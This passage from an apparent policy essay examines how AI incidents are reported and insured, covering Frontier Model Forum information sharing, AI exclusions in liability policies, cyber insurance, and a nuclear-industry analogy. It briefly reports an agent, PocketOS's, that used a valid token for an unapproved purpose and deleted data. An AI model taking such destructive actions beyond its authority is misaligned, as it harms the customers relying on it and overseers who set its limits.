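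Developers already share some information privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise safety or security, unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It has no separate category for a model's tendency to break its instructions, so members would probably classify an incident like those of the summer as a flaw or a capability.

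Confidentiality would let engineers describe mistakes more frankly. It would also make the effect of framing harder to trace, because outsiders could no longer compare a company's description of an incident with what it bought afterwards.

### Insurance

Insurers can influence spending without blaming anyone, by refusing to cover a loss or charging more to cover it. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions to general liability policies for injury or damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI, to be used in policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. These exclusions apply whether an agent misbehaved or had too much access. A company that loses cover bears more of the loss itself, so it has more reason to buy any safeguard that works,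 or to use less AI.

The two frames matter more in cyber insurance, where policies commonly distinguish a security failure, such as unauthorised access, from a system failure, such as an accidental outage, and may pay less for the latter. The PocketOS agent used a valid token for a purpose nobody had approved. An insurer that treats this as unauthorised access might pay in full, but one that treats the deletion as a mistake by the customer's own software might pay less or nothing. The customer would then have a financial reason to say that the agent had exceeded its authority.

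Some insurers cover AI failures instead of excluding them. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling policies that pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. To price a policy, an insurer has to know how well the system performed at the start, so such cover should encourage companies to pay for tests of behaviour. Cyber insurers have more often rewarded conventional controls. After ransomware claims rose around 2020, many made separate backups and stronger log-in checks a condition of cover, which they could confirm with a questionnaire or a scan.

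After Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which required its members to belong to INPO and considered INPO's evaluations when setting premiums. A badly managed plant could therefore cost its owner more to insure even before it had an accident. The AI auditors due by the end of December could eventually inform premiums in a similar way, but only if they publish or share ratings that insurers trust. Insurers would also need to know how often each model causes a claim before they could offer a discount for a safer one.
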